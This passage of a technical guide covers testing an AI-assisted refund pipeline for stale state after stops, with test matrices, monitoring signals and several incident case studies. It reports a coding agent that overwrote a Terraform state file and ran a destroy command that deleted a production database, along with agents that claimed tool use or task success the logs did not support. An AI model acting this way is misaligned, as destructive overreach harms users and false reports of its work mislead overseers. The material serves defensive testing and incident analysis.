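The three starting states are an empty folder, Monday's real file, and a planted file that wrongly approves all 100 of tonight's requests. The planted file should have tonight's request numbers, matching hashes and a valid expiry time, so that only its run ID shows it came from an earlier attempt. Monday's file fails several of the payment job's checks, so the job could reject it even if the run-ID check were broken.

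The table gives six cut points for the version of the pipeline that publishes a "running" record first. It assumes that a full review would approve 80 requests, 24 of them among the first 30.

| Cut point | Correct number of payments before any restart |
|---|---|
| Before the review replaces the old file | 0 |
| After the "running" record, before the first verdict | 0 |
| At item 31 | 24, or 0 after an abort |
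| After the last verdict, while the program is publishing the file | 0, or 80 if the rename worked but reported an error |
| After publication, before the payment job starts | 80, or 0 if a manager has stopped the run |
| After the job sends its 12th payment, before the reply | 11 or 12 |

Combining four endings, six cut points and three starting states gives 72 cases. The correct numbers are the same for all three starting states, so if the payments change with what was on disk beforehand, stale state has affected them.

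The shop can run 60 of the 72 cases today. The other 12 can't happen yet, because they require the model to refuse while only ordinary code is running. They should stay on the list, since they become possible if someone later lets an agent publish the file or make the payments. Each additional form of refusal tested, such as a refusal in prose, adds six cases for now.

Yuan and colleagues' data also suggest how long each case should be. One triggering event was enough for 23% of their failures, 50% needed two, and 17% needed three. An old file followed by a stop makes two events, and a restart makes a third. The full procedure is then:

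1. Set up a fresh copy of the pipeline, with a test payment service that records every request.
2. Put the starting state in place and start the run.
3. Force the ending at the cut point.
4. Let the payment job start at its usual time. Keep watching until every lease, timer and retry has had time to run out.
5. Compare the payments with the table, and look for leftover work.
6. Restart the run and let it finish. Each approved request should have exactly one payment.
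7. Reject the release if any case fails. After a fix, run all the cases again.

### Checking the records, not the agent's report

AI in Testing Daily's *Cross-Layer Cancellation and Orphaned Execution Fencing in Agentic Testing* (2026) describes a small test in which an agent starts a three-second write and the tester cancels it after one second. The tester then watches the database and the list of running processes for four seconds. The test passes only if no write reaches the database and every child process has ended, whatever the screen or status code shows. Four seconds is enough because the write is due within two. A pipeline that retries after ten minutes needs a longer observation period, or a clock that the tester can speed up.

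For the refund pipeline, the tester has four places to check:

- **Database:** which refunds the payment service accepted, and from which run.
- **Queues:** payment messages still waiting, and retries due later.
- **Processes:** helpers that are still running, on every machine the run used.
- **Files:** decision files, locks, temporary files and cached answers.

The agent's own account can't replace these checks. In one report that Chen and colleagues discuss, a coding agent described starting a server, opening the browser's developer tools and inspecting a request. The user had never given it access to those tools, and the log contained no such calls.

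Agents also overlook wrong information that arrives without an error message. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) ran 1,920 trials that tested agents on six models with faults in their tools. The agents noticed a problem in 91% of trials when the tool reported an error, but in only 59% when it returned a well-formed wrong value. They also reported problems in 27% of trials that had none. Prompting them to check after each call didn't close the gap. An old decision file is a well-formed wrong value, so an agent might easily miss it.

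### What ThinkingBox found

ThinkingBox, a test environment from Microsoft and several universities, measures how misleading surface signals can be. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) used it to run 507 business workflows, such as refunds and booking changes, 20 times with each model. The grader compares the final database with the correct one, and in 30 workflows it also checks the agent's last message. In an example from Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job*, an agent tells a hotel guest that it has added a request for a quiet room, but the special requests field is still empty.

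Across 12 models, 79,853 of 121,680 attempts failed. Most of the failures looked like successes.

| What the failed attempts had in common | Share of failed attempts |
|---|---|
| Ended cleanly | 85% |
| Ended cleanly after a tool call meant to change a record | 81% |
| The same, with no error in the last tool response | 67% |
| Left an extra, unintended change | 43% |

The third row covers 53,697 attempts, 44% of the total. Even if every successful attempt met that row's standard, at least 56% of the attempts that looked finished had failed. The figures pool strong and weak models, so a strong model should do better. In the full study, Claude Opus 5 had the highest success rate, at 66.5%, and completed 241 of the 507 workflows correctly all 20 times.

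ThinkingBox shows very little about refusals. Every attempt starts from a clean state, which makes the comparison fair but removes any old decision that an agent might reuse. API errors count as ordinary failures, and none of the four failure categories covers refusals by the model or a classifier, so the results don't show how many attempts ended that way. The software also collects the records when the conversation ends and then shuts the tools down, so it would miss a payment that went through a minute later. A tester can still copy its isolated sessions and its comparison of records, then add a file with an old decision in it, a forced stop, and a longer period of monitoring afterward.

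### What 300 clean stops show

If 300 independent injected stops lead to no stale action, the true rate of stale actions for those kinds of stop is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. If the rate were 1%, the chance of 300 clean results would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. For n clean stops, the upper limit on the rate is roughly 3/n, so one clean pass through 72 cases gives a limit of only about 4%, and getting down to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean stops.

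Whether 1% is good enough depends on how often the pipeline stops. A company with five stops a day could still have 18 stale actions a year. The shop, with two stops a year, would expect about one every 50 years.

The calculation assumes that the stops are independent. If the code behaves identically each time, repeating one case 300 times provides no more information than running it once, so the tester should vary the item, the queue length and the moment of the stop. If each stop is watched for 15 minutes, 300 stops take 75 hours, or 7.5 hours on ten isolated copies.

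The limit is also an average over the mix of stops that the tester chose. A case that fails 40% of the time has an 8% chance of passing all its trials if it gets only five. The most dangerous cases, such as a stop in the middle of a payment, may deserve 300 varied trials of their own. The limit doesn't cover kinds of stop that nobody injected, so 300 crash trials without a failure are no evidence about refusals.

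A clean result is also meaningless if the check never ran. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, describes a personal assistant system with 4,286 unit tests and 827 automated checks. For months, 67 checks had been executing empty strings, so they couldn't detect anything. Wu now deliberately breaks the system to prove that each guard responds. The shop can do the same by removing the run-ID check from a copy of the payment job and running the planted-file case at the first cut point. The test should then fail, reporting 100 payments instead of none, and if it passes, the test is broken.

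### Signals to watch in production

Wu studied 22 incidents that had gone unnoticed for 13 hours to 60 days. People reading the system's output caught about 70% of the silent failures, while the automated tests mostly kept passing. In one case, a model turned a cached error page into an invented report of a crisis at the AI company Hugging Face. The 70% may not hold elsewhere, because the incidents came from one person's system and Wu included only those that had been silent for a while. The result is still a good reason to have someone read a few verdicts every week and to monitor more than error counts.

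Four measurements would expose most of the faults in the refund pipeline.

| Signal | Normal value | What a change may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Age of each verdict when the job uses it | Up to an hour | At 24 hours, the job is using last night's verdicts |
| Run-ID mismatches | 0 | The review never started, or a stopped run wrote its file late |
| Refusals at each step | 0 or 1 a night | The model or classifier has changed, or one complaint is blocking later items |
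| Payments accepted from a run after its confirmed stop | 0 | The fence isn't working |

A verdict's age, like its expiry time, counts from when the model produced the verdict. The alert should use the oldest verdict's age instead of the average age, because one 24-hour-old verdict among 99 that are half an hour old raises the average only from 30 minutes to 44.

A run-ID mismatch means the check worked but an earlier step didn't. Months without a mismatch may mean that the earlier steps are working, or that the check has stopped running. The shop can tell which by planting an old file for a test account once a month. A payment after a confirmed stop, which the payment service can detect by run ID, should trigger an immediate alert to someone, even at night.

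Each incident should also become a new test case. In Wu's review of 15 past incidents, the automated checks had prevented none of them, but the checks added afterwards could keep 87% from happening again.

### Faults that the tests miss

Stops that land at rare moments are the hardest to test. Suppose the payment job makes 80 payments in a run of about an hour, with a 10-millisecond gap between the last check before each payment and the payment itself. The gaps total 0.8 seconds, so a stop at a random moment has a 1 in 4,500 chance of landing in one. Even 300 random stops have only a 6% chance of hitting a gap. The tester can cover this case much more reliably by pausing the job inside a gap and stopping the run there.

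This doesn't work for every timing fault. In Yuan and colleagues' sample, 51 of the 198 failures didn't always occur, even with the right sequence of events. In 27 of these, the timing depended on an outside event that a tester could control. Most of the rest came from threads interfering with each other, and adding a single log line could make such a fault disappear.

Tests on fresh copies also miss faults that develop as a system ages. Yuan and colleagues found that 38% of failures occurred only in systems that had been running for a long time. A new copy of the refund pipeline has no expired payment keys or month-old cache entries, so some test cases should run on a copy that has processed a month of old queues.

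Outside services are a bigger gap in the tests because the shop can't inspect the payment provider's queues. The provider's test version may list a payment immediately even though the live service takes an hour. The shop can send small real payments to its own account, stop the run partway, and compare the result with the bank statement a few days later. Ten trials without a failure still wouldn't rule out a failure rate as high as 26%.

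The tests also can't cover a reader that nobody listed. If someone in accounts has a spreadsheet that imports decisions.json every morning, all 72 cases could pass while the spreadsheet keeps using Monday's approvals.

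## Tracing an incident to leftover state

The shop may not learn about that spreadsheet until a customer reports a second refund. The run at fault may have stopped hours earlier without an error, so an investigator does better to work backwards from that refund.

The board that investigated the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket started with the rocket's destruction and traced each event back to its cause (Lions, Lübeck and colleagues, 1996, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*). For stale state, the investigator can take five steps. The answers below are for the original refund pipeline.

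1. **Find the action that did the harm.** The payment provider's records show a $50 refund at 02:01 on Tuesday to a customer who had already received one on Monday.
2. **Identify the exact record it relied on.** The payment job read decisions.json at 02:00. The investigator needs the file as it was then, and a later run may have replaced it, so the job should save a copy of whatever it reads.
3. **Establish which run wrote the record, and when.** Monday's review wrote it, about 24 hours before the job used it again.
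4. **Find the stop that should have invalidated it.** The model refused item 31 at 01:10 on Tuesday, so the review never replaced the file.
5. **Ask why the reader accepted it.** The job checked only that the file was readable and contained approvals.

If the investigator stops at step 4, the shop will blame the refusal and perhaps rewrite its prompt, and the pipeline will pay Monday's customers again after the next crash. Step 5 leads to the run-ID check, which works no matter why the review stopped.

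The investigator should then test the explanation by replaying the night on a copy of the pipeline, once as it happened and once with the run-ID check in place. If the second replay still pays the customer twice, the explanation is wrong or incomplete.

### A coding agent deletes a course platform

On 26 February 2026, Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to move a website to Amazon Web Services (AWS). The agent used Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud resources such as servers and databases. A state file lists the resources Terraform manages, and the command "terraform destroy" deletes everything on that list.

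Grigorev already used Terraform for the platform behind his DataTalks.Club courses. He put the new site in the same setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, although Claude advised him to keep the two apart. The sequence below combines the written account by Grigorev, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, with a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*

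1. Grigorev had a new laptop, and the state file was still on his old computer. Without it, Terraform planned to create about 100 resources, where he expected five or six.
2. The agent was running without permission prompts and had already started creating them. Grigorev cancelled the run, but it left some duplicates behind.
3. He told the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the Terraform folder from his old computer so that the agent could compare the two sets of resources.
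4. The agent unpacked that folder over the current one. The old state file, which listed the whole course platform, replaced the new one. Grigorev didn't notice.
5. The agent suggested "terraform destroy" as a cleaner way to remove the duplicates, and Grigorev let it run.

The command deleted the network, the servers, and the database along with its automatic backups. AWS support found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see in his account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table alone held 1,943,200 rows, so the often repeated figure of 1.9 million rows understates the size of the whole database.

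The interrupted run left the duplicates, which gave Grigorev a reason to run a delete command, and the old state file determined what that command deleted. Fortune (2026) identifies a small setup mistake on the new laptop as the root cause. That mistake explains the duplicates but not the lost database. If the command had used the laptop's own state file, it would have removed only what the cancelled run had created.

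The old state file was also accurate, since everything on its list existed. The stale item was Grigorev's approval, which he gave for a short list of duplicates and which still applied after the agent had swapped the list. The earlier remedy for approvals would fit here, with the pipeline storing a hash of the state file with the approval and refusing to run the command if the hash has changed. A simpler safeguard is for a person to read the list of deletions first, but Grigorev describes the command as auto-approved in his timeline.

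Grigorev has since moved the state file to shared storage, turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS, and set up backups that neither the database nor Terraform controls. Each night a program restores the latest backup to a new database and runs a query on it. In his written account, he says that agents no longer run Terraform commands and that he reviews every plan himself.

In the interview, he argues that blocking commands is a weak defence because a capable agent can find another way to do the same thing. He would rather give the agent no way to reach production. But he has kept both projects in one AWS account because separate accounts seemed too much work for one person.

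Grigorev wrote that the agent was still deleting duplicates after he gave it the archive, but in the interview he said it had finished by then. The difference doesn't affect the explanation, and the agent's saved log could show which account is correct.

### ChatGPT shows users other people's data

ChatGPT's servers cache user information in Redis, a fast database. In March 2023, the servers queried it through an open-source library called redis-py, which reuses a pool of open connections. The library matched replies to requests only by their order. If a program cancelled a request after sending it but before reading the reply, the reply stayed in the connection, and the next request on that connection received it.

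*Off by 1* (drago-balto, 2023), published on 17 March, contains a short script that shows the effect. The script stores "foo" under the name "foo" and "bar" under the name "bar". It requests "foo", cancels the request, and then makes three more requests on the same connection.

| Request after the cancellation | Correct reply | Reply the program got |
|---|---|---|
| Get "bar" | bar | foo |
| Check that the server is responding | Yes | No |
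| Get "foo" | foo | PONG, the server's answer to the previous check |

A single cancellation therefore shifts every later reply on that connection by one place. drago-balto suggested closing the connection whenever a program cancels a request. Opening a new connection takes a little time, but closing the old one discards the old reply.

At 1 a.m. Pacific time on 20 March, OpenAI made a server change that accidentally caused a surge in cancelled requests. According to OpenAI, most of the misplaced replies caused an error because they contained the wrong type of data. Sometimes the type matched, and a user received another user's data.

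Some people saw the titles of strangers' chats. The fault may also have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active in a nine-hour period. These included names, email addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of credit cards, but not full card numbers. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline. It believed very few people's payment details had reached a stranger, because the stranger would have had to open a particular email or account page during those hours.

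The five steps lead to the cause. The harmful action was displaying the data, and the record behind it was a reply in a shared connection. Another user's request had produced that reply, and the cancellation should have invalidated it. The server accepted the reply because it had the right type, much as the payment job accepted Monday's file because it was readable.

OpenAI added the missing check, which confirms that cached data belongs to the user who requested it. This check also protects against replies that are misplaced for other reasons. The request number in each refund verdict serves the same purpose by tying the verdict to its request.

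The library took longer to fix. Version 4.5.3 protected only commands sent together in a group, according to a discussion among the library's users and maintainers in GitHub's *Canceling async Redis command leaves connection open*. A single cancelled command could still leave its reply behind until version 4.5.4. Hanwate (2023), in *CVE-2023-28859 redis*, attributes the remaining fault to an incomplete fix, and OpenCVE's *CVE-2023-28859* (2023) classifies it as CWE-459, incomplete cleanup.

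OpenAI described the bug as limited to the library's client for Redis Cluster, which spreads data over several machines. But drago-balto's scripts reproduced it with the ordinary client, so a team that relied on OpenAI's description could have wrongly concluded that it was safe. Even earlier, on 7 February, merunes-goldman (2023), in *[Bug] Aioredis cancellation of blocking operations stucks next operations* had reported a related fault in the same library.

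### An old plan overwrites a new one at AWS

Late on 19 October 2025, DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on, became unreachable in the Northern Virginia region. Its DNS entry was empty, so programs couldn't find an address to connect to. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces the empty entry to two programs that updated it at the same time.

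One AWS program, the Planner, regularly writes a new plan that lists the machines behind each DynamoDB address. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply these plans to DNS. Before an Enactor starts on a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied.

| Step | Slow Enactor | Fast Enactor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks that its plan is newer, and starts | |
| 2 | Keeps retrying several addresses | Applies a much newer plan to every address |
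| 3 | Applies its old plan to the main address, over the newer one | Starts deleting plans that are many generations old |
| 4 | | Deletes the old plan, which removes every IP address from the main entry |

The slow Enactor's check was correct at step 1 but out of date by step 3. The frozen payment worker had the same problem with its lease. A fence that compares plan numbers at each write would work here too.

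AWS did have a check at that point. According to a machine-made transcript in Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025*, DynamoDB engineer Craig Howard explained in a talk that every DNS update first confirmed that the Enactor still held a lock on that address. The slow Enactor presumably held the lock when it wrote the old plan. The lock controlled which Enactor could write, but didn't stop it from writing an old plan.

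The clean-up job selected plans by age, so it deleted an old plan that had just gone live. The deletion also left the system in a state that prevented every Enactor from applying a new plan, and engineers had to repair it by hand. A clean-up job should check that a record is not in use before deleting it.

The failure produced no DNS error either. Howard explained that a program asking for DynamoDB's address got a successful reply with no addresses in it. Claude's empty refusal is similar, since it also comes with a success status (200).

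Engineers identified the DNS problem by 00:38, 50 minutes after the outage began, and restored the entries by 02:25. The recovery then caused problems in EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual servers. EC2 manages its physical machines through leases that depend on DynamoDB, and many of these leases had lapsed during the outage. When DynamoDB came back, EC2 tried to renew them all at once, and the renewals took so long that they timed out and went back in the queue.

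AWS had no procedure for this. From 04:14, engineers limited incoming work and restarted some of the machines that manage the leases. EC2 had its leases back by 05:28, but customers still had trouble starting new virtual servers until 13:50. A shop with one payment job doesn't need to worry about mass renewals, but a company with thousands of leased workers should spread out the renewals and test what happens when all the leases lapse together.

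The records also made the fault hard to trace. Surfing Complexity (2025), a blog that discusses Howard's talk, lists three obstacles:

- The plans had long random identifiers, which people found hard to work with.
- So many alerts fired that engineers needed 15 minutes to find the useful one.
- The logs didn't make the order of events clear.

A run ID that includes the date and an increasing number would remove the first obstacle and help with the last.

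After the outage, AWS built a mathematical model of the system and found that the original design didn't have this fault. Later changes had introduced it. A team therefore needs to repeat its stop tests after each change to the pipeline, even if the original version passed them all.

AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the fault and add protection against incorrect plans. Its summary traces the incident back to the slow first Enactor but doesn't explain why it was so slow.

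### Retired code trades for 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, the US trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because one server was still running code that the firm had stopped using nine years earlier. This account comes from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2003 | Knight stops using a trading function called Power Peg but leaves the code on its servers. |
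| 2005 | Knight moves the counter that told Power Peg when an order was complete, and doesn't retest the function. |
| From 27 July 2012 | Knight installs new code in stages. The code reuses the flag that once switched on Power Peg. A technician misses one of the eight servers. |
| 1 August, from 08:01 | Knight's system sends 97 emails that mention "Power Peg disabled" before the market opens. Nobody acts on them. |
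| 1 August, from 09:30 | The eighth server runs Power Peg. Without the counter, it keeps sending orders after customers' orders are complete. |

Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in another 74.

The record in this incident was new and correct: a customer's order from that morning with the flag set to "yes". Seven servers handled such orders properly. Only the eighth was out of date, and it interpreted the flag as it would have in 2003. A check of the order's run ID or expiry time would have passed and missed the error.

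The shop would have a similar problem if "priority: yes" in decisions.json once meant "pay without review" and now means "answer the customer today". A machine still running an old copy of the payment job would pay those customers without review. The shop should give the new field a new name, add a format version to the file, and make the job reject any version it doesn't recognise.

Knight also had no check that compared the orders leaving the router (the program that sent them to the market) with the orders entering it. Another part of its system registered that the customers' orders were complete but didn't pass this on. The account where the unwanted shares built up had a $2 million limit, but it wasn't connected to anything that could stop the trading. In the refund pipeline, a rule that halts the job after 100 payments would be a crude version of that check. It wouldn't catch Monday's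 80 approvals, but it would stop an endless loop.

While looking for the cause, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. The flag then started Power Peg on those servers as well. Rolling back a recent change is usually sensible, but it is dangerous if new records are still arriving and the old code gives them another meaning. If the staff had started with step 1 and found which server was sending the extra orders, they could have disconnected it and left the others alone.

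Knight had already lost money to stale data once. In October 2011, it ran a weekend test of its disaster recovery. On Monday morning, a trading desk was still using the test data to set its prices, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight then restricted the hours of the desk's quoting system, made the system stop quoting after a trade, and added a check of the test data to its recovery checklist.

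The SEC criticised these repairs as too narrow and found that Knight had no way to test whether its other systems were using stale data. Such a test might not have caught the reused flag, because the orders were fresh. According to the SEC's order, a second person checking the installation could have caught it. In the settlement, Knight agreed to hire an independent consultant to review its controls and to pay $12 million (SEC, 2013).

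### A failed guidance unit steers a rocket

The first Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence on 4 June 1996. It carried two identical guidance units, one active and one in reserve, which measured its position and movement for the main computer. The inquiry board's chain, starting from the end, runs as follows:

1. The rocket broke up because it was flying at an angle of more than 20 degrees to the airflow.
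2. It had turned because the engine nozzles had swung as far as they could go.
3. The main computer had ordered this after reading data from the active guidance unit. Part of the data was a diagnostic pattern, which the computer treated as flight data.
4. The unit sent the pattern because a software error had shut it down. It had tried to store a number in a space that was too small.
5. The number came from a function that aligns the unit before lift-off. It serves no purpose in flight, but it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off.

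The extra 40 seconds were left over from Ariane 4, where they allowed a quick restart if the countdown paused in its last seconds, which happened once, in 1989. Ariane 5 didn't need this feature, but the engineers kept it so that the two rockets would share software. Ariane 5 also gained horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4, which made the number too large.

The incident therefore involved two kinds of leftover state. The alignment function kept running after it was no longer needed, and the diagnostic pattern was output from a component that had stopped. The main computer treated a message about a failure as a measurement, much as Cloudflare customers' rules treated a missing bot score as a low one on 18 November 2025. A marker for "no valid data" would have prevented this only if the computer had another way to steer.

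The rocket had no working backup when its active unit failed, because the reserve unit had failed about 0.05 seconds earlier for the same reason. *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency's announcement of the findings, describes the two failures as simultaneous, but the order mattered to the investigators. The rocket could send failure details to the ground only for the unit that failed first, so the details from the active unit existed only in its memory. The investigators got them because searchers found both units among debris spread over about 12 square kilometres of mostly swamp and savanna.

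Lions and colleagues recommended that the Ariane 5 rocket send more data to the ground whenever a component fails. Each step of an AI pipeline likewise needs to record more data when it fails. If the review and the payment job both crash but the log records only the first crash, an investigator can't tell how many refunds the job had paid.

The board also recommended that guidance units keep sending their best estimate after an error. That goes against the usual advice to fail closed, but a rocket can't pause for someone to review a missing measurement, and a unit that has shut down can't restart in flight.

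The board confirmed its explanation by examining the code, reading the units' memories and reproducing the failure in a simulation. It also set aside a real fault. From 22 seconds, the hydraulic pressure that moved the main engine's nozzle fluctuated about ten times a second. The board considered this significant but found no connection with the loss. An investigator who had started from a list of everything unusual could easily have pursued this fault first.

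### Comparing the five

| Incident | Residue | Missing check | Effect of the first repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terraform, 2026 | Duplicates from a cancelled run, an old state file, and an approval for a list that had changed | Is this still the list that Grigorev approved? | Deleting the duplicates destroyed the production system |
| ChatGPT, 2023 | The reply to a cancelled request | Does this reply belong to this request? | The library's first fix left single commands unprotected |
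| AWS, 2025 | An old plan that a slow program was still applying | Is this plan still the newest? Is anything using it? | DynamoDB recovered, but the rush to renew leases overloaded EC2 |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Retired code on one server | Does this server know what the flag means now? | Removing the new code spread the fault to other servers |
| Ariane 5, 1996 | An unneeded function and the output of a stopped unit | Did this data come from a working unit? | The automatic switch to the reserve unit failed, because that unit had already stopped |

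None of the first repairs worked completely, and at Knight and in the Terraform incident they caused further damage. The code review tool trusty-review also broke again, on a token limit that its startup test had missed. Before making a repair, a team should list which programs will read the remaining state and what each will do with it. At Knight, that list would have included seven servers about to run old code on new orders. Cloudflare's kill switch on 5 December 2025 needed the same check, because later code still read the label on the rule that engineers had switched off.

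None of the five incidents began with a model's refusal, and an AI agent took the harmful action only in the Terraform incident. OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026), an entry in its AI incident database, also cites overreliance on the agent and inadequate safeguards. The ChatGPT leak affected an AI product, but the fault was in ordinary caching code. The other three are analogies, useful because their investigators published so much detail.

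Published incidents are also a selected sample, because they tend to be large, public or embarrassing. A stopped run that harms nobody rarely gets a report. AWS lists seven public summaries of major events from August 2019 to October 2025, about one a year, which is too few to cover every fault at a company of that size. Second-hand lists also add errors. RapidFlow Automation, a newsletter, counts at least ten cases of agents destroying systems or data between October 2024 and February 2026, but it dates the Terraform incident to December 2025, about two months too early.

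Five such cases can't show how often a stopped step leads to harm, because nobody knows how many stops did no damage. A company can work out the rate for its own pipeline by recording every stop and checking whether any later action relied on what the stopped run left behind.
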